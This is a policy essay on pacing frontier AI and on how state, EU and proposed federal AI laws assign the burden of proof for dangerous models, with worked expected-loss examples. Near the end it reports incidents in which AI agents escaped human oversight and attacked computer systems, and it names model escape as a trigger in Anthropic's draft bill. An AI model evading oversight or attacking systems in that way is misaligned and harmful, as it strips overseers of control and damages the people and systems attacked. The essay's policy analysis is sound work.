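Amodei calls stopping "infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects enormous benefits, especially in medicine, and he believes that companies can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it no longer believed this last point. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Amodei asserts, but does not argue, that the right choices can make the risks very small. Anthropic's promise to stop would be easier to rely on if the company said what evidence would change its mind, since otherwise only the company can judge whether the time has come. Amodei's concern about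 rivals is a stronger argument, but it applies to stopping unilaterally, which Lifland's plan is meant to avoid.

Häggström replies that a company on track to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever its competitors do. Gan's racing model partly supports this, because one company's restraint still lowers the danger somewhat. But a company that stopped would also lose some of its influence over the others. A 60-day wait at Anthropic is easier to defend than stopping, since the company already recommends that wait for everyone and would give up much less.

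Other critics doubt that there is a runaway process to slow down. Mark Riedl, a computing professor at Georgia Tech, told Scientific American that AI companies are jumping on a "hype train" about AI that improves itself. Giansiracusa, another sceptic, expects progress to continue, whether or not it gets faster. METR's finding that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast with AI's help is evidence that progress has sped up, but it does not show that progress will keep speeding up. If the acceleration doesn't continue, a long pause would sacrifice benefits for much less protection than Gan's scenario suggests.

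Even people who accept that AI self-improvement is dangerous may doubt that a law could define it. Amodei acknowledges that self-improvement is a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have used AI for years to write code that filters data. At the other, an AI might one day build its successor without human involvement. A waiting period avoids drawing a line between the two, but it applies only to models with "significantly greater" capabilities, so someone has to decide what counts as significant. A company could also release many small improvements, each too minor to trigger the wait.

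Lifland would rather limit the computing power that companies use for AI research. A regulator would then not have to define "self-improvement", but it would still have to know what the computers were being used for. Gan notes that cloud providers can tell whether a customer is training a model or running one, which would help auditors enforce a pause on training. But much AI research involves running models to write code and design experiments, and from the outside this can look the same as serving customers.

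## How do present AI laws and bills deal with uncertainty?

None of the pacing proposals has become law. Three American states have passed laws that mainly require AI developers to disclose information, and Congress is considering bills that would let the government stop a model. These measures differ most in their default while nobody knows whether a model is dangerous, such as letting the company release it. Whoever wants a different result has the burden of proof.

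### What the burden of proof decides

In the earlier loss table, a dangerous technology causes a loss of 100 without a restriction and 20 with one, and restricting a harmless technology causes a loss of 10. Restricting is better if the chance that the technology is dangerous is above about 11%.

If the government may restrict a model only after showing that it is more likely than not to be dangerous, it cannot restrict one with a 30% chance of being dangerous. The expected loss is then 30, although a restriction would have cut it to 13. If the developer must instead show that the chance of danger is below 1%, it cannot release a model with a 5% chance, and the expected loss is 10.5 rather than the 5 expected from releasing it.

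The mistake is bigger when the government has the burden of proof, but it may also be rarer. If models with a 5% chance of danger are more than about three times as common as models with a 30% chance, putting the burden on developers causes greater losses overall.

Assigning the burden of proof therefore means choosing between a gradual and a forceful response. When the evidence is poor, a dangerous model goes unrestricted if the government must prove danger, while even a harmless model is fully restricted if the developer must prove safety. A power to ban dangerous models can also be weak in practice. If the government could win its case against only one dangerous model in five, the power would prevent about as much harm as a mild rule that made every dangerous model 20% less harmful.

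AI bills usually specify how large a harm must be but give only a vague standard for how likely it must be. The July version of the FRONTIER Act, a House bill, defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *The FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Officials would have to decide whether a 1% chance is "material", and that decision could matter more than whether the threshold is 50 people or 500.

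### State laws that gather information

After California's governor vetoed a stricter AI bill in 2024, he asked a group of experts for advice. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), led by Jennifer Tour Chayes, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Fei-Fei Li, recommended beginning with disclosure, because developers know far more about their models than anyone else. One of its examples is the tobacco industry, which hid its own evidence that smoking was harmful.

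The report recommends acting before a disaster happens, since nobody has to see a nuclear weapon explode to know that it would do great harm. But early rules can be hard to change later, so it favours measures that produce evidence: publishing safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, letting outsiders assess the risks and collecting reports of incidents. Legislators can then use the evidence to decide what else is needed.

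California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, largely follows this advice. It applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and its main duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risks, and a report on each new frontier model. They have 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

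New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. According to *New York RAISE Act* (The Paypers, November 2026), it has the same revenue threshold as California's law but gives developers only 72 hours to report an incident, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. The version the legislature passed in 2025 would also have banned releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the governor negotiated a version that dropped the ban and was closer to California's law.

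Illinois's SB 315 also takes effect at the start of 2027 and is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (Morrison Foerster, July 2026) says the audits start in 2028. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes all three laws as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Under this approach, a developer does not have to prove that a model is safe before releasing it.

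The fines by themselves are too small to deter a large developer. For a company with $50 billion in revenue, a $1 million fine is 0.002% of a year's sales. Publicity and the risk of lawsuits probably matter more. SB 53 also penalises companies for breaking the promises in their own frameworks, which gives them a reason to promise less. An audit that only checked whether a company kept its promises would not remove that incentive.

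Anthropic said when it endorsed SB 53 that the law would formalise practices that it and many other frontier companies already followed. The law is therefore easy to obey, but the immediate gain in safety is small. Its main value may come later, if competitive pressure leads a company to stop publishing safety information. Ziosi (2026) notes in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law will also affect AI governance elsewhere.

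### The European Union's two approaches

The EU's AI Act puts more of the burden on developers. It presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if training it took more than 10²⁵ computing operations, a tenth of California's threshold. Unless the developer persuades the European Commission that its model is an exception, it must test the model, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft.

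These duties have applied to new models since August 2025, and older models have until August 2027 to comply. Developers do not need approval before release. Since August 2026, however, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The company with $50 billion in revenue could be fined up to $1.5 billion. The Commission can also require a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, but it has to justify a withdrawal, whereas a developer has to justify an exemption.

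For high-risk uses of AI, such as screening job applicants, companies must show that they meet the Act's requirements before they sell a system, although they can often do the assessment themselves. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to December 2027, and to August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as toys and lifts. It did so mainly because the technical standards that companies would use to show compliance were not ready.

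Making companies meet standards that didn't exist yet would have been unreasonable. But because of the postponement, a company that could not show in August 2026 that its hiring system met the requirements could keep selling it. A legislature that expects its standards to be late could avoid this by adopting simpler interim rules, such as a duty to register the system and report serious failures.

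### Four American proposals

Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that three serious frontier AI bills were before Congress by early December 2026. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

The MONITOR Act, which Senator Adam Schiff introduced on December 3, would require companies to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This would put the burden of proof on the developer. Independent organisations would evaluate the models.

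The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the House, would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before the companies deploy them, even internally. Testing before internal use matters because a company may use its most dangerous model for research long before selling it. Models would have to meet government standards. Celeste Maloy, the draft's one Republican sponsor, says companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their systems go into wide use (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026).

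The SAFE AI Act is also the only one of the three that deals directly with pacing. The government could limit how fast companies' AI capabilities grow, or the resources they put into development. It could also require enough human oversight to rule out fully automated AI research. But most of these measures would start only after 18 months, when AI time horizons could be 32 times as long if they keep growing at the current rate. The power to order an emergency halt would start almost immediately.

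The revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It relies on independent evaluators and sets no binding federal safety standards, so a company could release a model unless the government acted to block it.

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published in October, would make blocking a model much harder. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026), the government would have to show a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage or more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The danger would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Only a federal judge in Washington, DC, could order the suspension.

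The table runs roughly from measures that put most of the burden on the government to those that put most of it on developers.

| | Trigger | Default while nobody knows | Strongest power | Time to act | Reversing a mistaken default |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| State laws | A new frontier model or a safety incident | Release | Fines | Incident reports within 15 days in California, 72 hours in New York | Impossible once weights are public |
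| Anthropic's draft | An imminent catastrophic risk | Release | Court order suspending a model | Evaluators report within 72 hours, then a court decides | Impossible once weights are public |
| FRONTIER Act, revised | Signs that a model is dangerous | Release | Blocking a model | Once a new regulator has set up evaluations | Impossible once weights are public |
| EU rules for general-purpose models | Training above 10²⁵ operations | Release, with safeguards | Restricting or withdrawing a model | In force now | Impossible once weights are public |
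| SAFE AI Act draft | Internal or external deployment | Government tests first | Blocking a model, limiting growth in capabilities | Emergency orders almost at once, most rules after 18 months | Fairly easy: allow it later |
| MONITOR Act | A planned release | No release | Refusing approval | Before each release | Fairly easy: approve it later |

The last column supports putting the burden on the developer for models whose weights a company intends to publish. The difference is smaller for a model that stays on the company's own computers, because the company can withdraw it. A bill by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran would strengthen that option by requiring a "kill switch" for AI systems. Holding a model back can't be fully reversed either, since users lose the benefits in the meantime and a rival may get ahead.

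Some proposals fall outside this range. Senate negotiators have drafted a duty of care for AI companies and a power to block unsafe models (Stan, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, 2026). Under a duty of care, disputes about proof mostly arise after someone has been harmed. That gives a developer a reason to use what it knows, but no company can pay for damage that exceeds its assets. At the other extreme, a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders would permanently ban superintelligence (Barrett, *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, 2026). Even a developer that proved its system safe would need Congress to change the law.

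### Why Anthropic wanted a judge involved

Critics say Anthropic's draft would require the government to prove too much. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, points out that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the Commerce Department or the independent evaluators. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to consider the harm of *not* blocking it. But a judge who had just found an imminent risk of catastrophe would be unlikely to ignore that harm.

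The word "imminent" is a bigger problem. If a company published a model's weights, a criminal might need a year to turn them into a weapon. The danger might not count as imminent on the day of release, but after that day the government could no longer prevent it.

Anthropic had reason to want protection from arbitrary decisions, because in the summer of 2026 the government used export controls to shut down two of the company's most advanced models after what Politico called a "whirlwind series of phone calls". Rep. Ted Lieu's office says the models had such advanced hacking abilities that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". So the US government can already act forcefully against a model without a frontier AI law or a clear standard of proof. Anthropic's draft would bar every other federal agency from suspending a model. Hashim reports that it is also written to stop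 state legislatures or courts from suspending one because of catastrophic risk. Calvin thinks this would probably make it harder to get a court order against a model than it is under existing law.

Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic said it would revise the draft. A revised bill could meet both concerns by requiring less proof for a short delay than for a long one. If restricting a harmless model for a year causes a loss of 10, holding it back for a month causes a loss of about 0.8. If a month of testing would reveal any danger and the other losses are as before, the delay is worthwhile when the chance of danger is above about 1%, compared with 11% for the year-long restriction. If the tests would catch only half of dangerous models, the threshold rises to about 2%.

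An agency could therefore order a month's delay on fairly weak evidence, but would have to persuade a judge to extend it. The law would also need to limit repeated delays, or the agency could avoid the judge by ordering a new delay each month.

### Can anyone prove that a model is safe?

Putting the burden of proof on developers works only if some evidence could meet it. *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, an opinion article in the Washington Examiner, argues that the necessary tests don't exist yet. Researchers can learn a lot by attacking a model to find its weaknesses, but they can't say how much testing is enough to call it safe.

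Suppose a model has a 20% chance of being dangerous, and a test catches half of all dangerous models and never fails a harmless one. If the model passes, the chance that it is dangerous falls only to about 11%. Getting the chance below 1% would take five such passes, on tests that miss different things. A regulator that required a chance below 1% might approve almost nothing, while one that accepted a single pass would approve half of the dangerous models. Both could be applying the same approval requirement, so a licensing law needs to specify what evidence is enough.

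The regulator also needs people to examine the evidence. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), commenting on one proposed framework, warns that an approval requirement is only as strong as the agency's capacity to keep up with new models. In that framework, the agency is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan (2026) says a forerunner of the FRONTIER Act would have authorised $100 million a year for CAISI, compared with its current $15 million.

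Private evaluators could add capacity, and the Washington Examiner article argues that licensing them would attract money and talent to AI testing research. But developers may choose lenient ones. Anthropic's draft would let evaluators certify themselves and accept payment from the companies they examine, as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. Charlie Bullock, whom Hashim quotes, expects evaluators to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The Institute for Security and Technology notes that there are only about five frontier companies, so the government could do the assessments itself, perhaps faster and more independently. That is a good argument for the SAFE AI Act's embedded evaluators, if CAISI can hire them.

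### Should companies regulate themselves?

Under self-regulation, companies write their own safety rules and decide whether they have followed them. The best argument for it is that companies know their models better than officials do and can change a rule in days. Under SB 53, companies still write their own frameworks, but they must publish and follow them.

Some people think even this is too demanding. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* describes how the Trump administration's policy has centred on winning the AI race against China by removing obstacles to innovation, including burdensome regulation. American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* says supporters of a single national standard also worry about a patchwork of state laws.

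The present state AI laws impose little burden, either individually or together. Their main duties fall on the largest developers, many of which already did most of what California's SB 53 requires. A company that reports incidents within New York's 72-hour deadline will also meet California's 15-day deadline. Complying with different state laws would become a serious burden if states began to impose conflicting rules, or if dozens of them each required a separate audit.

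Replacing state laws with a federal one can also leave a gap before the federal system is working. ARI objected that the July version of the FRONTIER Act would have overridden state laws immediately, while the private auditors it relied on would have taken years to set up. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called an earlier draft the best federal framework yet proposed but thought it would do more harm than good as written because it overrode so many state laws. A bill could avoid the gap by keeping state laws in force until the federal system is working.

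Other critics think disclosure is too weak. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other groups told Senate leaders that transparency would keep falling short without binding federal standards. They cited incidents that summer in which AI agents escaped human oversight and attacked computer systems. Schiff compares AI with social media, where he thinks Congress failed by letting companies regulate themselves (*With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*, 2026). Anthropic also called in June for going "beyond transparency" to binding regulation (Quartz, 2026), but its own draft would never let the Commerce Department set standards for what counts as a safe model.

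The administration has also moved away from relying on companies' goodwill. Trump signed an order calling for voluntary government reviews of AI models, but Hashim and colleagues say that MONITOR's approval requirement would in effect formalise what the administration already does. A White House body, the SI Force, has given frontier developers until December 31 to hire outside safety auditors. Developers thus face some of the burden of a licensing system without written rules on what they must prove.

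The critics who want binding standards have a stronger case than those who would rely on disclosure alone. The summer's incidents became public, but the state laws give officials no clear power to stop a model based on what they learn. Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors had far more power than these officials and still acted too late. A disclosure law would be more useful if it specified in advance which findings would let the regulator delay a release, and for how long.
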